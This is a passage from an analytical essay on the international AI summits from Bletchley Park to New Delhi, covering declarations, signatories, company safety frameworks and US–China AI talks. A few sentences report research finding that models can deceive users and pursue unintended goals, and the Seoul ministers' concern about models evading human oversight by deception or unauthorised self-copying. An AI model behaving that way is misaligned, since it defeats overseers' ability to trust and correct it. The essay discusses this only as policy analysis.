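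The coalition is not a legal entity and asks very little of its members, who make no financial commitment. Its organisers call it "an informal network" and "not a new layer of governance". Much of its work is introducing members to one another and publicising what they already do. Its online hub lists 25 projects to make AI greener and 41 that use AI for environmental purposes. It has also published a roadmap for technical standards with the main international standards bodies, and started a group on AI and the oceans that has more than 30 members.

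The Resilient AI Challenge, an international competition to compress AI models so that they use less energy without losing much accuracy, was more ambitious. It came out of a working group at the Indian summit in February 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the winners in Geneva that July. The project began in Paris and continued through New Delhi, which is modest evidence that the partnership between France and India outlasted the summit they co-chaired.

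A guide to help governments buy sustainable AI was due in the second half of 2026. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Coalition for Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* also advertised a networking breakfast with the French company Mistral AI on 20 October and another in its series of research presentations. The coalition was active that autumn and had roughly doubled its membership since its launch, but it is harder to identify a data centre that uses less electricity because of it. Eighteen months is a short time in which to expect that result.

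Both projects have followed through better than the many summit announcements that disappear within a year. They have not yet shown that a third group can act on a large scale, and neither works mainly on AI risk. Current AI's interest in auditing is the closest to work on AI risk, since an auditor who can examine a model for bias might also learn to examine it for dangerous abilities.

### Governing AI risk without the United States

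One objection to a third group is that American companies train most of the world's frontier models. Even if India and France agreed on an excellent safety test, they could not make an American laboratory run it.

Tisné and Lalani have a partial answer, though neither was responding to this exact objection. Tisné wants countries to have alternatives so that they depend less on a few companies' models. Lalani was concerned with the damage AI can do to public institutions and human rights, and thought countries outside the West were already finding their own paths to "AI sovereignty". Much of that damage happens where people use AI, and the Nigerian government, for example, does not need American consent to decide whether its courts or police may use a particular system.

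Using public alternatives to reduce a country's dependence on frontier AI works well for many harms, but not for the most severe ones. If a terrorist used an American model to start a pandemic, the disease would reach Nairobi even if every hospital in Kenya used small, open and carefully audited models.

A stronger answer would rely on the group's size. The EU, India, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Brazil together form a market that no AI company would want to lose, and they could require safety tests before a company sells its models there. Several of them also have AI safety institutes that could share the testing. American firms already adapt to European rules they dislike, so the group's requirements could affect American developers without a treaty. The United States might later prefer to help write the rules.

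None of these governments agreed to anything like this in Paris. Market rules also apply much less to a model that a company uses only internally, and such a model could be dangerous before anyone offers it for sale. A group that tried to impose conditions on American companies would also have to withstand American pressure, and it might not stay united, because Japan, South Korea and much of Europe depend on the United States for their defence.

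Tisné and Caroli would therefore probably disagree less about what happened than about what such a summit is for. For someone who worries most about catastrophe from frontier AI, success means getting the United States and China into the same agreement, and other countries' signatures cannot make up for the absence of either. Someone who worries more that a few foreign companies will control an essential technology can reasonably count Paris as a success, because countries that depend on those companies started to organise without waiting for the United States. This second approach still includes one of the two powers, since China signed the declaration. If the United States stays away for long, China will be by far the strongest AI power among the signatories, and the others will have to work to keep it from dominating the group.

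## The argument that France left AI risk out

People who worry about catastrophe from frontier AI tend to have another objection to using Paris as a test of whether Europe can bring the United States and China together. They argue that the two governments could not have agreed on AI risk there because France never asked them to. In their view, the quarrel over the declaration was about inclusion and the environment, so the summit did not show whether a European host could get both governments to sign something about dangerous models.

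Few critics put it in these terms, since most were angry about the summit and had little interest in assessing European diplomacy. But it follows from their complaint, which depends on how thoroughly France had dropped the subject of AI risk.

### From "safety" to "action"

South Korea dropped the word "safety" from the name of its summit before France did, and added innovation and inclusion as themes, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. Bouverot, Macron's envoy, defended the French choice on a podcast, saying that the word tended "to focus on the risks", according to Tech Policy Press. She told MPs at the Assemblée nationale that she wanted to make AI concrete, with examples from medicine, industry and schools, and that people would fear it less once they had tried it.

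The summit still included risk under its "trust in AI" theme, led by Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency. More than 20 states, about 50 civil society groups and about 30 companies took part in the preparatory discussions. In the French Presidency's press kit, the organisers promised work on cybersecurity, disinformation, ethics, discrimination and "the serious risks that could result from malicious use". The kit's page on trust does not mention the possibility of losing control of AI.

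The organisers were more dismissive at the summit itself. Bouverot opened it by saying it was time to move "from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", according to Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet recalled banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". In his speech that evening, Macron promised to protect copyright and children but did not mention any severe risk.

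Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher, wrote for RUSI that France had "excised" discussion of risk rather than just deprioritised it. That is too strong for the summit as a whole, which had a trust theme and at which leaders were due to discuss how to mitigate AI's risks. But the description is about right for loss of control, and close to right for the declaration, which had only three sentences on trust and safety.

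### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park had asked for a shared account of the science of advanced AI, a little like the UN climate panel's reports. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. Nearly 100 experts, led by Bengio, were asked to summarise the evidence without recommending policies. They finished an interim version in time for Seoul and the first full report in time for Paris.

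The experts sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society. They found good evidence that AI was already causing some harms, such as scams and fake sexual images, and growing evidence for others, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They broadly agreed that the models of the time could not escape human control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought a loss of control in that period was implausible, and others thought it was likely. They also found that every existing method for managing the risks had serious limitations.

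According to Transformer, Bouverot had said there was "no evidence" for catastrophic risks. The experts' view of the risk of losing control of early 2025 models was closer to hers than her critics acknowledged. But this was a poor reason to keep the subject off the agenda, because the models were changing every few months. The developer Anthropic also pointed out that its own research had found models could deceive users and pursue unintended goals if companies did not train them very carefully.

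The Safety Report would have suited France, because its section on systemic risks covers jobs, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, which made up most of the French agenda. The organisers' stated aim for the trust theme was to build on "an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues", according to Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*. The report, published less than two weeks before the summit, was the closest thing to such a consensus.

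The International AI Safety Report got very little attention in the main programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in his RUSI article that the organisers had relegated discussion of it to a back room, and in a social media post that the discussion took place in a hotel room offsite. Bengio spoke at so many side events that CSIS called him "omnipresent" there. The declaration does not mention the report, though it could have welcomed it without committing anyone to its findings. The computer scientist Ali Knott pointed out the omission in *Paris AI Summit summary*.

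### What the companies had promised

The Paris summit was also the deadline for companies that had signed the Seoul commitments to publish their safety frameworks. In these documents, the companies would explain how they measured the severe risks of their frontier models. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company had to state at what point a risk would become "intolerable" and how it would stay below that threshold. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

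Three of the sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published detailed policies before they signed, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded. METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its later list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has frameworks from twelve companies, but two of these, Magic and Nvidia, joined after Seoul. That leaves ten of the original sixteen:

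| Original signatories | What they had published |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | A safety framework (xAI's was a draft) |
| IBM, Samsung | Something narrower |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Nothing |

The list has no publication dates, so it does not prove that all ten met the deadline. But several frameworks appeared very close to the deadline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed new ones from xAI, Microsoft and Amazon in his post *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*.

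The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies a week after the summit and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta and xAI were among the ten, even though both had published frameworks. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Even OpenAI and Microsoft had been vague about their thresholds.

Still, seven companies that had no detailed policy before Seoul had one soon after the deadline, if not before it. This is a decent result for a voluntary promise, and the deadline probably helped, because progress then stopped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from that December, still counted twelve companies with published policies. (The companies that had missed the deadline may simply have been the least willing.)

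The press kit had said that the summit would "take stock" of the companies' commitments, but Campos and Touzet wrote that the programme left out any follow-up on them. According to CSIS, companies showed off new products on stage instead of their frameworks. The participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on the frameworks, which took place in hotels around Paris.

A public review would have been awkward for France as host, because its best-known AI developer, Mistral, had not published a framework. Some critics thezvi quoted suspected Mistral of shaping the French agenda, and pointed out that one of its co-founders, Cédric O, used to work with Macron. That connection does not show that anyone changed the programme on Mistral's behalf.

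France could also have involved both powers through their companies, without asking either government to sign anything. In January, the Carnegie Endowment had suggested that Paris could bring companies' safety practices closer together, because Chinese companies had just made their own version of the Seoul commitments. They had agreed to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, and to be open about what the models could do. France could have invited American and Chinese developers to present their plans in the same session. DeepSeek, the Chinese company attracting the most interest, had no framework to present. But the session would have taken little effort, and it looks like the most practical step France could have tried on AI risk.

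### What the critics wanted instead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thanked the French government in his statement but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous abilities, using outside evaluators as well as the companies' own tests. He was blunter on the podcast *Hard Fork*, where he said officials should think about how their words would sound in a year or two because "some people are going to look like fools" (transcribed by the blogger Manton Reece, 2025). AI has advanced so quickly since then that the science fiction banners now look wrong.

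A summit on Amodei's proposed agenda would have dealt with AI risk much more fully than the Paris one did, but it would not have united the two powers, because China would not have signed. The first item on the agenda was that democracies must lead in AI and stop authoritarian countries from using it to establish military dominance, partly by controlling the supply of chips.

In its recommendations of 6 February, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thanked Macron and Bouverot for their "personal leadership" and for the summit's "clear focus on Action". According to CSIS, it later called on countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. In The Guardian's *‘Engine of inequality’*, its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said he felt he was living in a disaster film where people deny that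 an approaching asteroid exists.

In a statement to Davies for *'Devoid of any meaning'* (2025), Tegmark also said that countries had declined to sign the text because it was weak. That fits the reason Britain gave, but not the objections American officials reportedly had. Nor does a weak text generally stop governments from signing. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, although it also left out frontier AI.

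The call not to sign put campaigners in an odd position once Washington had refused, because a boycott in the name of safety is hard for the public to understand when the most prominent boycotter has just mocked concern about safety. Some campaigners said they were proud of both the British and American refusals. Mowshowitz thought Britain was right to refuse but complained that the United States had done so for the wrong reasons, after demanding some of the omissions that made the text so bad.

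Other critics had different objections. David Leslie, who directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Davies that the declaration did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms", by which he meant the harms AI was already causing. He also wanted more discussion of fair terms of trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and of who gets access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, thought words like "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing without a shared definition. She said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

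The critics agreed that the declaration was thin but disagreed about what France should have added. Tegmark wanted it to address AI risk, while Leslie wanted France to take the subject it had chosen more seriously. Only Tegmark's objection bears on whether Europe can bring the United States and China together on AI risk.

### France's defence

Bouverot told French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" and to help AI develop towards good outcomes. In Context's *Q&A* she warned that AI could worsen the damage social media does to children, including to their self-esteem. But she objected to the focus on catastrophe at Bletchley Park, which she thought was part of the excitement after ChatGPT came out. She also thought companies had already made plenty of commitments, and that the next job was to make these compatible with each other.

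The diplomatic part of the defence is that AI's wider harms and a share of its benefits matter to more countries than catastrophic risks do. Macron told the summit that he wanted "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet" (Anadolu Agency, *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations*, 2025). A summit devoted to catastrophe would have offered less to the many governments with no frontier developer.

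There is some later evidence for this. Before a UN meeting on AI governance in 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. France seems to have understood what governments wanted better than its critics did. (Ranking something first does not mean refusing to discuss anything else, of course.)

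Some outsiders also welcomed the change. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas was glad to see the move away from talk of existential threats. An essay in Tech Policy Press argued that politicians had adopted "AI safety" as a conveniently vague term that let them work on real problems such as cybersecurity while placating people who feared human extinction.

These are good reasons for a broad agenda, but they do not explain why France gave frontier risk so little of it. More than 100 countries would presumably still have come to Paris if Bengio had presented his report to the leaders for half an hour. The Bletchley Park summit is weak evidence that a focus on catastrophe keeps countries away, because Britain deliberately capped attendance. Before the Paris summit, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, suggested combining the two subjects by having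 countries that received help with AI commit to good safety practices in return. The Carnegie Endowment, which had been fairly sympathetic to France's plans in July 2024, advised France to "go further than simply denying the current framing" of the risks.

### Would a text about AI risk have done better?

A declaration centred on AI risk might have satisfied Britain, if its complaint about national security was sincere. The United States would have been less likely to accept one, given Vance's speech and the reported American objection to mentioning existential risk. Critics who imply that France lost the American signature by leaving out AI risk are therefore probably wrong.

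Ó hÉigeartaigh argued more carefully for a narrow text. He thought rules about the security of the few most advanced models threatened Vance's programme less than most proposals did, because they would not require broad regulation across society. He also thought the United States and China might start with the threat from criminals and other non-state groups that could use AI to attack infrastructure or commit large-scale fraud. Both countries have far more computer systems to defend than any criminal gang does, so both lose if such attacks become easy.

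A text like this would have avoided the problem with Amodei's agenda, which treated China as the threat. It would also have fit Vance's view that dangerous technology is a problem in the wrong hands. It would have had a better chance in Washington than the declaration France wrote, though that declaration had little chance, and the new administration had left the staff who knew most about testing models out of its Paris delegation. But it would have omitted loss of control, the danger that worries many of the critics most.

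The critics disagreed about where such a text should come from. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted a separate process for security risks because he expected a summit that mixed them with inclusion and economic growth to produce a watered-down result on everything. Campos and Touzet preferred to start with a two-track summit, with one track on frontier AI and another, for a larger group, on public benefits. If that failed, they suggested creating a new forum and pointed to the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power during the Cold War. They credited such meetings with helping to create an international forum on nuclear safety.

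The Geneva conference also began with the benefits of a technology, so the precedent supports France's approach more than those who cited it perhaps intended. But Geneva brought together technical experts from rival governments, which the Paris summit mostly did not do.

If France had put one sentence about terrorists and biological weapons into the January draft, it would have learned from the American response whether Washington objected to the whole subject of AI risk or only to words like "existential". France would have risked little, since the United States refused to sign anyway.

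## Would another host have won both signatures? Four summits compared

The best available test of whether another host or a different declaration would have won both the American and Chinese signatures is to compare Paris with the three other summits in the series. They took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in New Delhi in February 2026.

| Summit | Host and format | US president | United States | China | Severe risk in the text |
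|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Britain; about 100 invited people | Biden | Attended, signed | Attended, signed | Warning of "catastrophic" harm, few commitments |
| Seoul, 2024 | South Korea with Britain; leaders online, ministers in person | Biden | Attended, signed both texts | Attended the ministers' meeting, signed neither text | Weapons, loss of oversight, a plan for risk thresholds |
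| Paris, 2025 | France with India; more than 1,000 participants | Trump | Attended, did not sign | Attended, signed | None; three sentences on trust and safety |
| New Delhi, 2026 | India; largely open to the public | Trump | Attended, signed | Attended, signed | None; one short section on "secure and trusted" AI |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that pursue something other than what people wanted. The United States and China both signed, along with 26 other countries and the EU. New Zealand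 joined in October 2024.

The signatories were much more careful about what they would do. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, and accepted that policies might differ with "national circumstances". They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies. China and the United States could both sign without changing any of their own rules.

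The Seoul summit produced two government texts. At an online leaders' meeting on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU adopted one of them, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). China was not asked to sign this declaration. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as at Bletchley Park. China might well have refused if asked, since the leaders promised to promote "democratic values" and backed a code of conduct from the G7.

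The ministers' meeting the next day is a fairer test, because China was there. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories of the ministers' statement, with the United States among them and China missing. British officials added that China had attended in person and joined the discussions on safety. The Independent also reported that China took part in the talks without signing. (CSIS later credited Seoul with only 11 signatories, a figure that fits the leaders' text and leaves out the ministers' one.)

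The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) covers severe risk in more detail than any other text in the series. The ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They also accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries.

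British officials did not say why China had not signed the statement. One plausible reason is that the ministers gave AI safety institutes a "unique role" in setting guidelines for testing, and China did not yet have such an institute. Another is that the passage on outside evaluations would have applied to Chinese companies. A change of host is unlikely to be the main reason, because Britain helped to run both summits while Biden was president, and China signed only at the first.

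### New Delhi

India held the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. It admitted 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The United States and China both sent less senior delegations than they had to Paris. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. He was joined by under secretaries from the State and Commerce Departments and the ambassador to India, Sergio Gor, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

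In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He thought AI governance had to be local, and that a focus on "speculative risks" protected the leading companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had promised to help start. He still saw a need for domestic rules to protect children and workers and win the public's trust.

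Kratsios used most of the speech to sell American AI. He wanted other countries to build what he called sovereign AI from American chips and models, kept within their own borders. He announced loans and other finance from several American agencies, a plan to include foreign countries' leading AI companies in American export packages, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help poorer countries use the technology.

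Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led China's delegation. According to IAPS, he promoted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, open-source AI and the next World AI Conference in Shanghai. Perrigo (2026) wrote in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that China was "all but absent". China still endorsed the declaration, so it was evidently willing to sign without much interest in the summit.

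Kratsios told governments on Friday 20 February that they did not need to join "purely symbolic" international efforts. The next day, the United States appeared among the endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text that mostly takes note of voluntary projects.

India had planned to publish its summit declaration on the Friday but waited a day to gather more signatories. "We are just trying to maximise the number," its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 by then and hoped for 80. The list reached 88 on the Saturday. By the following Tuesday, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's embassy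 in Belgrade posted a copy of the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) with 89 names, including China and the United States. That copy lists Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between the Saturday and the Tuesday.

### What replaced the warning

The New Delhi Declaration has a short section called "Secure and Trusted AI" instead of a passage on severe risk. One sentence in it resembles the 2023 Bletchley text, whose signatories affirmed that deepening their understanding of the potential risks, and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". The 2026 signatories noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures" and welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks.

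The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. IAPS also found no reference to frontier AI, although Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

The companies' promises had also moved away from the severe risks covered in Seoul. In New Delhi they agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who heard people discuss everything from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but said none of it reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful and thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

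Kratsios's speech did not cause the mild wording. EU officials had circulated a nearly identical draft on 10 February, six days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). India, like France, therefore arrived with a finished text. But the draft is marked "revised", so some government, possibly the American one, had presumably asked for changes before then.

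### Three explanations of the Paris result

The American refusal in Paris has three main explanations: the change of government in Washington, Europe's weak standing with the two powers, and the text that France chose. Each implies a different result at the other summits.

If the change of government was decisive in the US refusal to sign in Paris, the Biden administration should have signed at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and it did. What to expect in New Delhi depends on why the new government refused in Paris. The Trump administration signed in New Delhi, alongside China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, so by then it did not oppose every shared text, or every text that China signed, whatever its position in February 2025.

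A milder version of this explanation is that the administration declined in Paris because it was three weeks old and had no AI policy yet. The New Delhi signature fits this well, because by February 2026 the White House had published its AI Action Plan and Kratsios had a programme to promote. But almost any later signature would fit it too, so New Delhi is weak evidence for it.

Europe's standing explains the results less well. Bletchley Park won both signatures and Seoul, with South Korea in the lead, did not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a European host were the obstacle. The obstacle may have been an EU host specifically, since Britain had left the EU and was closer to Washington than France was, and Vance's complaints in Paris were about EU law. But Paris is the only one of the four summits with an EU host, so the other three can show only that hosts outside the EU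 sometimes succeed.

India was hardly neutral either. Perrigo described China as India's "strategic adversary", yet China signed. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that no host has much influence, because companies develop frontier AI almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. He saw no "forcing function" that would make the two coordinate with anyone else. If Leicht is right, whether they sign depends less on the host's nationality than on how little the host asks of them.

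The wording of the declarations explains more than the choice of host does. American officials reportedly disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the Paris declaration, along with its language on diversity, ethics, the environment and the UN. The New Delhi Declaration contains none of these words and does not name the UN, but it covers several of the same subjects in different terms. It refers to "democratizing AI resources" and making them affordable instead of inclusion, and to energy efficiency instead of sustainability. It also uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its preamble includes a promise to respect national sovereignty.

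Washington's endorsement of the Indian text is the best evidence that France could have kept much of its agenda and still had a chance at the American signature. All 27 EU countries endorsed the same text, which weakens the excuse that any wording acceptable to dozens of governments was bound to offend Washington.

The text cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Bletchley signatories also wrote about inclusion, climate and the UN's development goals, and the leaders in Seoul called for "gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable AI. The Biden administration signed both texts. The Trump administration refused to sign a text with similar language in Paris, then signed one without it in New Delhi. The explanation therefore needs both the change of government and the choice of text. This combined account fits all four American decisions, but it would be more convincing if someone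 had proposed it before New Delhi and the result had then confirmed it.

None of this explains China's choices. It signed three very different texts and stayed out of the most specific one. It accepted a warning of catastrophe at Bletchley Park, human rights language in Paris, and a text with neither in New Delhi. China seems to care more about whether a text would lead to outside scrutiny of its companies.

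Britain objected to the Paris declaration's treatment of global governance and national security. Yet it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has even less on governance and refers only to "security" in AI systems, not to national security. If those objections had been Britain's real reasons for not signing in Paris, they should have kept it from endorsing the New Delhi text too. Ministers may have had other reasons to please India, or may have lowered their expectations, but the endorsement strengthens the suspicion that Britain was following Washington in Paris.

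### Host and text changed together

India had more to offer the United States than France did, so its success may not be due only to a better text. During the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter China. Nolan saw this as a sign that relations were warming significantly after a quarrel over Indian purchases of Russian oil. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that the two countries also signed their own AI declaration. Having just gained India as a partner, the American government had good reason not to embarrass it over a non-binding statement.

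Relations between Washington and Beijing had changed too. A year after the new tariffs of February 2025, the two governments had a truce in their trade war, so signing the same document was less awkward for both. They went on to discuss AI directly in 2026.

However, India co-chaired the Paris summit, so its involvement alone was not enough to win the US signature. Macron's office was in charge, though, which weakens this evidence.

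Imagining the two texts with their hosts swapped helps separate the host's influence from the text's. If India had put the Paris declaration to the United States in February 2026, Washington would probably have refused despite its friendship with India, since Kratsios attacked climate and equity by name and criticised a UN process that the declaration supports. It is much less clear whether the United States would have signed the New Delhi text if France had offered it in February 2025. Vance could have found little in it to object to, but he might still have preferred a public refusal, and his government would hardly have had time to read it. These are only guesses, but they suggest that the text mattered more than the host.

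Brookings took the American endorsement in New Delhi as a sign that Washington might be open to voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new institutions. That describes American policy there well enough, but it does not explain why Washington declined to sign the Paris declaration, which was also non-binding.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, was harsher. She told AFP that an endorsement from the country that "held out in Paris" showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved". But the Paris and New Delhi texts both posed little threat to the industry, and the United States endorsed only the second. To win Washington over, a text has to avoid certain subjects as well as be weak.

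### Both signatures or a warning about AI risk

Seoul and New Delhi suggest a trade-off between addressing severe risk and getting both powers to sign. China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, which discussed severe risk in detail, but both China and the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which left the subject out. A host that wants everyone to sign therefore has a reason to prefer the Indian approach.

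France left out severe risk at the Paris summit and the United States still did not sign, so avoiding the subject does not guarantee both signatures.

Bletchley Park is the opposite exception, since the United States and China both signed a declaration that warned of catastrophe. This may be because the summit was small and covered one subject, and because ChatGPT was less than a year old and governments had not yet settled into fixed positions on AI. Biden and Xi were also due to meet in California two weeks later, so both sides may have wanted to avoid a fight. A host today could copy the small guest list but not the other conditions.

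Another possibility is that hosts lose signatures mainly by asking governments to do something about a danger, and lose far fewer by describing it. The Bletchley signatories described catastrophic harm and promised mostly to study it, while the Seoul ministers promised thresholds and support for outside evaluations.

The separate summits on military AI support the same conclusion. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a "modest" call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the more concrete blueprint produced at the next one, in Seoul. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the first meeting had been about "creating shared understanding" and the second was moving towards action. The Hague summit also shows another European host winning China's signature, which is one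 more reason to doubt that the host's nationality matters much.

If this is right, Beijing might still accept a paragraph like the one from Bletchley Park. Washington has become harder to persuade. American officials reportedly objected in 2025 to any mention of existential risk, and Kratsios dismissed "speculative risks" a year later. But neither France nor India offered the Trump administration a summit text with a plain warning about a danger such as biological weapons, so it is unknown how the administration would respond. Kratsios was speaking about policy in general, and officials who dislike talk of extinction may still accept a warning about terrorism.

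### What four cases cannot establish

The United States and China each signed at three of the four summits, which leaves one American refusal and one Chinese absence to explain. The host, the size and format, the text, the American president and the state of US–China relations all changed between summits, some of them several times. With more possible causes than cases, several explanations will always fit. The comparison can rule out a sweeping claim, such as the one that Trump's government would never sign alongside China, but it cannot measure how much each cause contributed.

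The wording of the declarations is supposed to help explain who signed, but hosts also choose that wording partly with likely signatories in mind. India even held its declaration back for a day to collect more signatures. If India dropped the words Washington disliked because its officials had watched France fail with them, then the New Delhi result is partly a consequence of Paris and should not count as a fully separate case. In that case, France also had the harder job, because it went earlier and had to deal with a new American government.

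Signatures are a crude measure of engagement, because a government that barely read a statement can sign it alongside one that fought for a paragraph. China's near-absence from New Delhi suggests that some governments do sign with little involvement. Records of the negotiations would be more useful than another summit, especially if they showed what the United States asked India to change before 10 February and whether China ever saw the Seoul ministers' statement as something it could sign.

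Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, which would put a European host in front of the Trump administration again, though one outside the EU. If the Swiss offer another text like New Delhi's and the United States refuses it, Europe's standing will look like a better explanation for the American refusal in Paris than it does now. An American signature would count against that explanation, but it would not show whether both powers can agree on AI risk unless the Swiss put that subject back into the text.

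## Whether Washington and Beijing need a European host

In 2026 the United States and China mostly managed to come together on AI without a third party. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to start a government dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. No European government is known to have helped.

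### The direct route

The two governments had already tried direct talks on AI. Biden and Xi agreed to them in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May, but no second round followed. In November 2024 the two presidents also agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at the military AI summit in Seoul, China had declined to sign a text containing much the same principle. China may have objected to something else in that text, but it was evidently willing to accept the principle in a deal with Washington alone.

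Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took charge of American preparations for the next summit. In mid-September he said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). On 20 September he met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, where they discussed trade and AI (The Korea Times, 2026, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*). Bessent said afterwards that they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*).

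The American side proposed the alert system, according to *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Caixin also reported that American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks. That probably made agreement easier, because the two governments could discuss accidents without first settling their biggest dispute about the technology.

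Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match almost word for word. The two countries would hold a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange would take place "by November" in the American account and "in November" in the Chinese one.

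The main difference is what the two sides called the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use his term. The Chinese government kept writing "AI", as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a reader of the White House text could easily think the two governments had set up talks about those systems alone.

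The same summit produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups because they could help stop disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel covers

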